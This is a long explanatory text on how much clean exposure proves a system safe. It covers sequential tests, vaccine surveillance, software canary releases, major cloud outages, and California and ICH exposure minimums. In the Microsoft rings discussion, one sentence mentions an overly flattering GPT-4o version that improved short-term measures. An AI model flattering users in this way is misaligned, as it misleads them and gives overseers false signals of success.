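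Two other recalls followed a similar pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records 12 citations in less than two months for the way Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, with no collisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed an incident in which an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road it could not cross. A count of injury crashes would have missed the school bus problem. As a service grows, its cars will keep encountering situations that they rarely or never encountered when it was smaller.

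### What fleet growth changed

In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use, and 100,000 cars would already be mass use. He compared this with aviation, where most types of large airliner have been safe, but a regulator certifying a new type has to judge whether it will be an exception.

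Strigini is right about the decision, but Jones's point about scale has held up. By early 2026, Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week, or over 200 million a year, nearly ten times as much as RAND's hypothetical fleet. At that rate, it can cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. Its apparent advantage over human drivers is also far larger than the 25% that Kalra and Paddock expected to be the minimum for practical injury comparisons. By the exact method used above, a fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's human benchmark could probably demonstrate an improvement in about 1.7 million miles, which Waymo now drives in three days. But if its death rate were as high as the human one, Waymo would still need more than 40 years to estimate that rate to within 20%.

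Kalra and Paddock were also right that the public would start using the cars before the evidence arrived. They recommended pilot programmes, rules that change as evidence comes in, and other methods such as simulation, which a later section covers. Bayesian methods that count evidence from before launch can also reduce the miles needed, to 69 million in one calculation. RAND later argued for early adoption in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, on the grounds that widespread use would bring more miles and faster safety improvements. Strigini notes that this raises an ethical question about shifting risk between present and future road users, since people on the road in the early stages bear the risk of producing the evidence.

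Before each software release, Waymo compares test results with safety criteria set in advance. It uses its crash record only afterwards, to check whether that process worked. A good record on city streets is a reason to trust the process when Waymo expands to another city, though the freeway incidents are a reason to trust it less when Waymo expands to a different kind of road.

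## Can a team stop counting as soon as the results look good?

The gates described so far have a fixed length, and the team judges the result at the end. But teams watch their results every day and want to expand as soon as they are good enough. They can do so safely only with a test designed for repeated checks, because with an ordinary test, each extra look can give an unsafe system another chance to pass.

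A team that extends a 3,000-request stage to 4,740 after one failure raises the chance of passing a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit from 5% to 7.6%. If the team keeps moving down the earlier table of upper bounds, extending the stage after each failure, that chance rises to 9.4% by the third row and 10.8% by the fourth. Each row of the table is correct only for a team that chose that row in advance.

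If a single gate allows no failures, the team can check the results every hour without affecting the outcome. The system can't pass until the planned exposure is complete, and stopping at the first failure makes no difference because the system has already failed the gate.

The problem is worse when a team repeats a significance test, for example to see whether a new version performs better than the old one. The test produces a *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were really no difference. Researchers often call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance that two identical treatments will appear significantly different at least once as data accumulate:

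| Number of looks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

A team that tests a growing data set ten times at the 5% significance level has a 19% chance of a false positive. This is lower than the 40% chance for ten tests on separate data, because each look shares most of its data with the one before. But a team that keeps looking will eventually find a significant difference even if there is none. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows this on the dashboard of a commercial testing service, where two identical versions of a product crossed the 95% significance line.

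The simplest remedy is to plan a few looks and use a stricter threshold at each. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculation that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall error at 5%. McPherson also stressed that researchers should fix the number and timing of the looks in advance.

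### Wald's test

A *sequential test* lets a team check results repeatedly and stop early without raising the test's error rate above the stated level. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the *sequential probability ratio test*, in the 1940s for industrial quality control. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a version for counting side effects that works equally well for counting failed requests.

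The team first names an acceptable event rate r0 and an unacceptable rate r1. After k failures in n requests, the Poisson model gives the probability of the record at each rate. Dividing the probability at r1 by the probability at r0 and taking the logarithm gives

log-likelihood ratio = k ln(r1/r0) − (r1 − r0)n

Each failure raises the log-likelihood ratio by a fixed step, and each request lowers it slightly. Let α be the chance of rejecting a system at the acceptable failure rate and β the chance of passing one at the unacceptable rate. The team rejects the system if the log-likelihood ratio rises to ln[(1 − β)/α], passes it if the ratio falls to ln[β/(1 − α)], and otherwise keeps counting.

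Suppose the acceptable rate is 1 failure per 10,000 requests, the unacceptable rate is 5 per 10,000, and both error rates of the test are 5%. Each failure adds ln(5), or 1.61, to a running total, and each successful request subtracts about 0.0004. The system passes if the total falls to −ln(19), or about −2.94, and is rejected if it rises to +2.94. A system with no failures therefore passes after 2.94/0.0004 requests, or about 7,400, and each failure adds 1.61/0.0004, or about 4,000, to the number required. One failure is never enough to reject the system, but two are if they come within about the first 690 requests, since (2 ln(5) − ln(19))/0.0004 ≈ 690.

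| Failures so far | Pass on reaching this many requests | Reject if the latest failure came before this request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,400 | – |
| 1 | 11,400 | – |
| 2 | 15,400 | 690 |
| 3 | 19,400 | 4,700 |
| 4 | 23,500 | 8,700 |

The team can safely check the results repeatedly here because a system passes only when its record is at least 19 times as probable at the acceptable rate as at the unacceptable one. However often the team checks, an unacceptable system will pass at most one-nineteenth as often as an acceptable one. Wald's boundaries are slightly approximate because a failure can push the probability ratio past the upper boundary. In this example, the exact chance of passing a system at the unacceptable rate is 5.1%, and the exact chance of rejecting one at the acceptable rate is 2.9%.

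A fixed-size test would need about 18,300 requests, with up to four failures allowed, to keep the chance of each error (passing an unacceptable system or failing an acceptable one) at 5% or less. Wald's sequential test needs 11,500 requests on average for a system at the acceptable failure rate and 8,000 for one at the unacceptable rate. Under Wald's test, 48% of systems at the acceptable rate pass at 7,400 requests with no failures.

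The test controls errors only at the two rates the team chose. For a system with 2.5 failures per 10,000 requests, the test takes about 16,000 requests on average, sometimes many more, and the system passes 54% of the time. If that failure rate would be harmful, the team should choose a lower r1 and accept a longer test. It should also set a maximum length for the test and not pass a system that reaches it without a decision.

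Stopping early also requires exposures to arrive in a representative order. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a nuclear reactor's protection system that engineers tested on simulated emergencies in batches, one type at a time. The engineers could not stop at the first failure and count the emergencies up to that point, because a random order might have put that failure earlier or later. A service whose first thousand requests all come from weekday office users has the same problem.

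### Results that stay valid at any time

Wald's test ends in a decision to pass or reject, but many teams would prefer a running result they can read at any time. Johari and colleagues define an *always-valid p-value* as one whose error rate holds whatever rule the team uses to stop. If there is no real effect, the chance that this p-value ever falls to 5% is at most 5%.

A *confidence sequence* does the same for interval estimates. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of intervals, updated after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one sample size chosen in advance.

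The passing half of Wald's test gives a simple always-valid p-value for a failure rate. Suppose a team wants to rule out one failure in 1,000 requests and hopes its system is ten times safer. Dividing the probability of the record at the higher rate by its probability at the lower one gives

p = 10^k × e^(−0.0009n)

After 2,000 clean requests p is 0.17, and after 3,330 it reaches 0.05. A failure multiplies p by ten, and reversing that takes another 2,560 clean requests. Even if the team continues through any number of failures, a system with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of ever passing. To get a confidence sequence for the failure rate, the team would run a test like this for every possible rate and keep the rates that the tests have not ruled out.

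| Failures | Requests needed if the team chose this row in advance | Requests needed if the team may stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,330 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 5,890 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 8,450 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 11,000 |

A team that wants to be able to stop at any time needs 11% more exposure if it has seen no failures and 42% more if it has seen three. For averages in general, Howard and colleagues found that their best method kept intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very wide range of sample sizes. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so matching an ordinary interval could take up to about four times as much data.

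These intervals are wider partly because they let a team keep counting indefinitely, which few teams need to do. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) gets narrower intervals by having the team fix the earliest and latest points at which it may stop. The method relies on large-sample approximations, so it is better suited to common outcomes than to a gate that depends on two or three failures.

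A sequential test can finish sooner than a fixed-size test, even though it needs more data to reach a given precision. The planner of a fixed-size test must guess how large an effect to look for, and guessing too low means collecting more data than necessary. Johari and colleagues show that a sequential test with a strict error limit can match the fixed-size test's power with a smaller sample on average, because it stops early when the effect is large.

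The protection also holds when results are checked often. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect and tested the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Over these 241 checks, ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while the always-valid version kept the false positive rate below 5%. Software companies use such methods to compare versions during a rollout.

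### Weekly checks on new vaccines

Vaccine regulators face a similar problem, since some side effects are too rare to appear in trials and millions of people may receive a vaccine within months. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health plans sponsored by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, adopted sequential testing to check new vaccines every week. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) describes its use on a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents.

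Wald's test requires the user to name a particular increase in risk, such as a tenfold one, and a poor choice can delay detection. The network's *maximised sequential probability ratio test* uses whichever increase best fits the data so far. If c cases have occurred and the historical rate predicts μ, the test statistic is

c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

or zero if there are no more cases than expected. The team sets a critical value in advance, based on the error rate and the maximum length of surveillance. A statistic above that value is a *signal* that calls for investigation.

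For low platelet counts, the critical value was 2.86. By week 12, one case had occurred and 0.083 were expected, so the test statistic was 1 × ln(1/0.083) − 0.917, or about 1.57. With no further cases, the statistic had fallen to 0.63 by week 52. Two cases by week 12 would have given 4.45 and triggered a signal.

After 106 weeks and 119,972 doses, none of the outcomes had produced a signal. That alone is not enough to pass a safety gate, because the 5% error rate limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of missing a real risk. The main concern was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary. No cases had occurred, but only 0.18 were expected at the historical rate. By the rule of three, the data could not rule out a risk up to about 17 times the historical rate (3/0.18).

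Lieu and colleagues also applied the test to old data on a rotavirus vaccine that had been linked to bowel obstruction in infants and left the market in 1999. The test would have produced a signal in May 1999, roughly the 16th week of surveillance. Doctors' voluntary reports were also revealing the problem at about that point, so the test would have gained little time.

A larger study suggests a greater benefit. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) retrospectively applied a sequential test, month by month, to records of more than 43 million people from the national vaccination campaign. Among those aged 18 to 39 who received mRNA vaccines, the test produced a signal for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, on September 30, 2021. The signal was based on 11 cases after first doses and seven after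 second doses, roughly seven and nine times the expected numbers. The Korean authorities recognised the link in March 2022, more than five months later. The test produced no signal for colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition included as a check because the vaccines should not affect it.

The five-month gain may be too optimistic. Doctors in Korea had already heard about myocarditis from abroad and may have diagnosed it more readily. Insurance claims can also take three months or more to become available. Jeong and colleagues tested each age group, vaccine type and dose separately without correcting for the number of tests. They therefore treat the signals as hypotheses to investigate.

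Silva and Kulldorff, in *Continuous versus group sequential analysis*, recommend testing whenever new data arrive instead of waiting for more. But a single very early case can then cause an alarm. With a critical value of 2.86, one case is enough if fewer than about 0.02 were expected. Jeong and colleagues avoided this by requiring at least two cases for an alarm.

No sequential method can correct a bad baseline. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, early work at the Datalink seemed to show that an older whooping cough vaccine caused fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier trials had found. Recorded seizure rates had been rising, probably because the health plans had become better at collecting data.

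### Fixing the fault and starting again

When a system fails a zero-failure test, engineers usually fix the fault and restart the count from zero. This is less strict than it seems, because restarting discards the failure as well as the clean exposure before it. A team that can restart as often as it likes will eventually pass almost any system.

Suppose the gate requires 3,000 consecutive requests without a failure, the true failure rate is exactly one in 1,000, and the fixes don't change that rate. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so the chance of passing within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. By the 14th attempt, the chance exceeds 50%. Failed attempts can be short because each ends at its first failure. For a failure rate p and a required run of n requests, the system needs an average of about (e^(pn) − 1)/p requests to pass.

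| True failure rate | Chance of passing per attempt | Average requests before passing | Time at 100,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 19,000 | 5 hours |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.25% | 200,000 | 2 days |
| 3 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 2.7 million | 27 days |

A system with three times the permitted failure rate would therefore pass within a month on average. A rule that requires only a recent clean run gives very little protection in a busy service.

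Littlewood and Wright took up this problem because of the reactor protection system. The operator had offered to show, with 99% confidence, that the system would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies, which requires 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. The question was what to require if the system failed and was repaired. The regulator thought it cautious to repeat the same test, but Littlewood and Wright argue that the next test should be longer because an early failure is evidence of poor quality.

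Their first rule keeps a running total of emergencies, including those before a failure. The system needs about 6,635 with one failure and about 8,400 with two. After a failure at number 1,000, it needs 5,635 more without another failure. After a failure at number 4,602, it needs only 2,033 more, so a system that fails late faces an easier second test than its first. The rule also has the flaw described at the start of this section, because a system exactly at the limit has about a 2% chance of passing at one of the first three totals, instead of 1%.

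Littlewood and Wright prefer a rule based on the probability of getting through a stated amount of future use without a failure. For a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 emergencies, the test must cover a total of about 4,600 emergencies if there are no failures, 9,230 if there is one and 13,860 if there are two. Each failure adds roughly another full test, so the failure-free run required after a failure is always longer than the one originally required, however late the failure came. This rule is also more useful than requiring 99% confidence that the failure rate is low, because that still leaves a 1% chance that the rate is much higher.

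Both rules assume that repairs leave the failure rate unchanged. This is cautious if a repair works, but a bad repair can introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model does not cover that case. A later section discusses whether old data should count at all after a change.

A team can avoid relying on old data by treating each repaired version as new and dividing the 5% error allowance among the attempts. It might give 2.5% to the first attempt, 1.25% to the second, and half the previous share to each later one. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, the first attempt then needs −ln(0.025)/0.001, or about 3,690, requests without a failure, and the next three need about 4,380, 5,080 and 5,770. The total chance of passing any version with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or higher stays below 5%, even if a repair makes the system worse. This works only if the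 team counts every attempt, including those it abandoned early or later described as practice.

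## How do software companies widen a release, and what can a canary detect?

A team that runs a large online service may release new code 20 times a day, so it cannot spend a month on each gate. Many teams use a *canary release* instead. They send a small share of traffic to the new version, compare it with the old version, and then widen the release or withdraw it. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook*, reports that changes to code or configuration trigger most of the company's incidents. Testing before release catches some faults, but a test environment never quite matches live traffic.

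### How a canary release works

Google and Netflix developed Kayenta, an open-source tool that runs these comparisons automatically. *Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes the usual arrangement. The team sends a small share of traffic, such as 1%, to a few servers running the new version. It also starts the same number of fresh servers running the old version as a *baseline*, and leaves the rest of the service alone. The baseline servers have to be fresh because a server that has just started can behave differently from one that has been running for weeks.

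Kayenta then collects the metrics the team chose, such as failed requests and response times, and tests whether each one differs between the two groups. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, using weights the team set. The release continues if the score is high, and the tool restores the old version if it is low. If the score falls in between, the tool can leave the decision to a person.

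Both versions have to run at the same time because traffic changes from day to day. Google warns that a team judging a Monday release against the days before it may be comparing weekday traffic with weekend traffic. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Microsoft, comparing a product before and after a release reliably revealed only changes of 10% or more, while side-by-side comparisons often revealed changes of less than 1%.

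The team also has to measure the canary and the old version separately. If 5% of traffic goes to a version that fails on 20% of requests, the error rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which may look like ordinary noise. Separate measurements can still mislead if both versions share a database, because a canary that slows the database will slow the old version too, and the difference between them will shrink. Google therefore recommends checking absolute limits as well as comparing the two versions.

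Adding metrics increases false alarms, and Google suggests no more than about a dozen. If a team tests 12 independent metrics at the 5% level, a harmless release has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Splitting the 5% among the metrics, as in the earlier example of ten languages, would keep that chance below 5%, but the canary would then need more traffic to detect a real fault.

### Turning percentages into exposure

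The zero-failure gates in earlier sections compared a system with a fixed limit. A canary compares two measured rates, and chance affects both. If p1 is the old version's failure rate and p2 is the rate the team wants to be able to detect, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

requests. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.842 again gives 80% power. To tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.002995/0.000001, or about 23,500 requests per version. To tell one failure in a million from two in a million, it is about 23.5 million.

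In both cases the team would expect about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one. Larger faults take fewer requests to detect. If the new version fails on 20% of requests, a few dozen requests are usually enough, but detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.11% takes more than 1.6 million requests per version.

The canary would need about 15,700 requests instead of 23,500 if it were compared with all the remaining traffic rather than a small baseline, because that traffic would give an almost exact rate for the old version. Kayenta uses a fresh baseline, which requires more canary requests but makes the comparison fairer.

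Companies often describe a rollout as a series of percentages, such as 1%, 10% and 100%. The strength of the evidence at each stage depends on the percentage multiplied by the traffic and the waiting time. The table shows how long a canary would take to detect a doubling of the failure rate when compared with a baseline of the same size.

| Requests per day, whole service | 1% canary, 0.1% to 0.2% | 1% canary, 1 to 2 in a million | 10% canary, 1 to 2 in a million |
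|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 24 days | 64 years | 6 years |
| 10 million | 6 hours | 8 months | 24 days |
| 1 billion | 3 minutes | 2 days | 6 hours |

Suppose the middle service runs a 1% canary for an hour with no failures. The canary has handled about 4,200 requests, so by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,400. At full traffic, that would mean about 7,000 failures a day.

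The percentage of traffic sent to a canary limits how fast damage builds up. Suppose a service may fail on no more than 0.1% of its requests in a 30-day month. A release that broke every request would use up this allowance in 43 minutes at full traffic, but would take three days at 1%. Detecting a fault takes the same number of failures with a smaller canary, but they occur over a longer period, so fewer users are affected while engineers work out what to do.

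### Faster detection at Netflix

Kayenta's tests are valid only if developers check the results once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix developers ran them repeatedly to try to catch faults early, which can produce many false alarms for the reasons given in the previous section. The paper's replacement uses confidence sequences, which remain valid even if a developer checks the results after every observation.

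Lindon and colleagues describe two real releases. In one, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. In the other, a new version lengthened the delay between pressing play and the start of the video, which the test detected after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the estimated increase in the median delay was between 11 and 255 milliseconds. Netflix's older method would have taken at least 30 minutes to detect either problem.

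The new test compares the whole range of delays instead of the average, because a release could leave the average unchanged but make very long delays more common. Netflix worries most about long delays because they affect people whose connections are already slow and who are more likely to cancel.

Passing a good release takes much longer than stopping a very bad one. The team first has to choose a difference small enough to ignore. Suppose it will accept a change of up to one percentage point in the share of videos that take longer than any given time to start. By the formulas in the paper, a test at 95% confidence is certain to reach a decision within about 350,000 starts per version if the team checks the results once, or 1.3 million if it checks continuously. A fault that affected one start in 1,000 would fall within the accepted difference.

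### Faults that need time to appear

More traffic doesn't always make up for a short test. Suppose each server running a new version loses 100 megabytes of memory an hour and crashes when it has lost 10 gigabytes. A thousand servers running for an hour would produce 1,000 server-hours without a crash, while a single server would crash after about 100 hours. The first test has ten times the exposure, but no server in it runs long enough to crash.

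Other faults depend on the time of day or the length of a task. Google notes that performance problems typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run in the middle of the night may miss them. It also notes that a canary for a slow job, such as encoding video, has to last at least as long as the job. Microsoft keeps a new version in each stage for a number of busy periods, such as workdays, before moving it to the next.

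Xia and colleagues describe how Microsoft combined such waiting times with side-by-side comparisons. The company divides a product's users into groups called *rings* and runs an experiment in each ring before moving to the next.

| Ring | Users | Usual length | Changes the team looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Up to several hundred | Days to 1 week | Serious bugs, or reliability worse by about 10% |
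| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | The same, and any drop in use |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | About 3% in reliability, 1% in the main measures of success |
| General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | About 0.5% or less in the main measures of success |

In 2018 data from Microsoft Office, 35% of rollouts in the two staff rings showed a significant change in basic measures such as crash rates or loading times. Of these, 79% showed it within the first three days. A three-day limit would have missed the other 21%, which showed it only in the seven-day results.

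Xia and colleagues calculated that a second week would reveal a significant change in only 3% of the rollouts that had not already shown one, and concluded that a week was usually enough. But they assumed that the difference between versions would stay the same in the second week and that waiting would only add about 20% more users, so their calculation doesn't measure how often faults first appear in the second week.

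About 30% of rollouts in the two outer rings also had significant changes in the basic measures. Most of these changes were too small to detect in the staff rings, but outside users also use a product differently. When Microsoft tried a new default view in its Word app for Android phones, most of the outside volunteers who sent comments liked it. In the experiment, however, engagement rose only among people who edited documents, about 30% of users, and fell among those who just read them. Microsoft redesigned the feature. A harmful change can also improve the short-term measures, as with the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that a later section covers.

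### Four outages

Since 2024, three companies that already practised staged rollout have had large outages. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. The company released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it sent updates to the program's threat-detection rules, including this one, to everyone at once.

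CrowdStrike had relied on an earlier stress test, an automatic checker and the success of four previous updates of the same type, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Four successes are very little evidence, since even if the updates had been comparable, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been 53%. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports a difference that made them not comparable. Updates of this type could refer to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20, and the new update was the first to use the 21st.

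The crash came the next time Windows sent CrowdStrike's program the relevant kind of notification, so a canary on a few computers would probably have revealed it. CrowdStrike now sends each rule update to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each one. It also lets customers choose when and where they receive updates.

Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025 involved code that had gone through a staged rollout (Google's incident report, republished by its customer Ventrata in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025). On May 29, Google began a region-by-region release of a new check on customers' usage limits. The faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout, so exposure to the fault was zero however many requests each region handled.

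On June 12, someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and the checking program crashed around the world. The staged rollout of the code could not have revealed the fault, and the policy that triggered it bypassed staging. Engineers had built an emergency switch for the new code and finished applying it within 40 minutes, but the largest regions took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

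Google promised to spread such data gradually and to put new code in critical programs behind switches that are off by default. It believes a switch would have let engineers catch this fault before it reached customers. That seems right only if their tests had also included a policy with blank fields.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two outages within three weeks. The first happened on November 18, 2025, while the company was gradually changing the permissions on a database. Every five minutes, another program used that database to build a file for recognising automated visitors, and the change made the file too large for the software that read it. Cloudflare sent each new file to its entire network, so an oversized file could cause failures everywhere even though the database change was gradual (Cloudflare, 2025).

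The gradual rollout also made the problem harder to diagnose. Some parts of the database produced good files and others produced bad ones, so the network kept failing and recovering, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally again about three hours after the first errors.

On December 5, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a fix for a security flaw when the fix caused an error in an internal testing tool. Engineers turned the tool off with a setting that applied worldwide without a gradual rollout, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*. Cyber Daily reports that this second change triggered a bug in the company's older software. Cloudflare (2025) estimated that the failure affected customers with about 28% of its web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes. The engineers had bypassed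 the staged process they were using for the fix because the second change looked harmless.

Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which gives configuration changes a gradual rollout, health checks and automatic reversal by default. In 2026, it announced that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages. Microsoft also puts configuration changes to its Azure cloud service through the same stages as code changes.

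CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had a reason to send some data everywhere at once: attackers change their methods quickly, and a delayed update leaves customers unprotected. But the Netflix results suggest that a canary can reveal a severe fault within seconds or minutes, so even a very short one would have been worth the delay. Google's outage would have been harder to prevent this way, because a canary for the code would have had to include the rare policy change, and testing the policy itself in a canary would have required a system that could keep the change in one region.

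### Frequent, visible and reversible faults

Canary releases prevent many ordinary failures. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* cites an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for food delivery, uses canaries for more than 80% of its service releases. They expect canaries to matter more as AI writes more of the code, because careful human inspection may not keep up.

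These companies mostly want to catch crashes, errors and delays, which are common enough to appear in a small sample. On a busy service, engineers can detect an error rate rising from 0.1% to 0.2% within hours. A fault that harms one user in a million might not appear until the last stage.

The fault also has to change something the team measures. Error codes are easy to count, but a server that quickly returns wrong answers may appear healthy. Comparing the two versions doesn't help in that case, because both will have the same error rate and response time.

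Finally, restoring the old version has to end the harm. Google's method of choosing a canary's size considers only whether the service is available, and a footnote in its chapter excludes incidents such as data leaks. If a fault exposed a customer's records on every request, a 1% canary on a service with 10 million requests a day would leak about 2,100 records in half an hour, and withdrawing the release would not recover them. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but it took until July 29, ten days later, for about 99% of its Windows installations to be back online. A small first stage still limits how many people such a fault can reach, even when the comparison cannot detect it.

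## What minimum exposure do regulators require?

Software companies mostly set their own exposure requirements, but for cars, medicines and aircraft, a public body often sets a minimum that applicants must reach. We can judge that minimum by working out what rates of harm a clean record of that length would rule out, and comparing them with the harm people are worried about.

### California's 50,000 miles

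California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the rules the state adopted on April 28, 2026. A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

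In California, light vehicles need at least 100,000 test miles before launch and heavy trucks need a million, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. Light vehicles must drive all these miles in the state. Truck companies can count up to 400,000 miles per phase from other states if conditions there are comparable and the companies supply equivalent safety data (Cannon, 2026, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*).

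If a light vehicle completes 50,000 miles without a death, the rule of three implies that its death rate could still be as high as 3/50,000, or 6,000 per 100 million miles. That is about 5,500 times the human rate of 1.09. For a truck that completes 500,000 miles without a death, the upper bound is about 550 times the human rate.

A record of 50,000 miles without a reported crash, a distance Waymo now drives in about two hours, would be weak evidence even about ordinary crashes. A fleet with the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles would have a 91% chance of achieving that record, and a fleet that crashed ten times as often would have a 39% chance.

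The rules set no maximum number of crashes. Companies report crashes, hard braking and certain system failures, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges each application as a whole. Before the DMV permits a commercial service, it must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define, according to Inside Global Tech.

In the first phase, a lack of crashes may also reflect the safety driver's skill. California used to count every time the automated system was switched off, including for routine or precautionary reasons. Under the new rules, it counts only the times the driver took over because the system could no longer drive reliably. These takeovers are better events to count because they can reveal a dangerous fault before anyone is hurt.

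### Where the number came from

In an early draft, the California DMV wrote the threshold as "X number of miles" and asked for suggestions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, replied that no single figure would fit every system, because some are more complex than others and operate in more difficult conditions.

California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) bases the 50,000-mile minimum on testing data from companies that had already received permits for driverless testing. It bases the 500,000-mile minimum on truck testing in other states and on the longer routes and higher speeds of trucks. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles because they drive on fewer routes. The DMV did not derive any of these minimums from an acceptable crash rate. Past applicants' mileage shows how much testing was enough to get a permit, but not how much was enough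 to show that a vehicle was safe.

According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, Kodiak and Stack, two developers of driverless trucks, called the thresholds arbitrary. Knight-Swift, a trucking company, said 500,000 miles was too few to compare driverless trucks with human-driven ones. Both objections seem right. The thresholds are arbitrary as measures of risk, and 500,000 miles is less than 0.2% of the 275 million miles needed for the simplest test of the death rate.

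The DMV kept the figures. It agreed that mileage alone does not fully represent safety, but argued that the minimum would produce enough road data to check the claims in a company's safety case. Driving 50,000 miles serves this more modest purpose reasonably well. A fault that forces the driver to take over once every 10,000 miles on average has a 99% chance of appearing at least once over that distance. A fault that occurs once every 500,000 miles has only a 10% chance, but a commercial fleet driving 50,000 miles a day would encounter it about every ten days.

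### Fifteen hundred patients

Drug regulators have used a fixed minimum for much longer. ICH is a body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common testing standards. For drugs meant for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995) calls for about 1,500 people to take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year.

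For the smallest of these groups, ICH says that if 100 patients take the drug for a year with no serious side effect, there is reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year. The same calculation, known as the rule of three, gives an upper bound of 0.5% to 1% for the six-month group and 0.2% for all 1,500 patients.

The numbers also reflect experience and practicality. ICH asks for fewer patients to continue for a full year because it observed that most side effects first appear within a few months. It does not expect trials before approval to characterise side effects that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. A group of 1,500 patients has a 22% chance of including no cases of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, and an 86% chance if the side effect affects one in 10,000.

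The minimum can also change with the drug. ICH asks for more patients if animal studies or similar drugs suggest a particular danger, or if the benefit is small. Preventive treatments for healthy people may also need more, because only some of those people will benefit. ICH accepts fewer patients when the disease is rare.

### The RotaShield vaccine

Lieu and colleagues tried out their sequential test on RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The vaccine sometimes caused *intussusception*, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it, but this harm was too rare for the trials to detect reliably.

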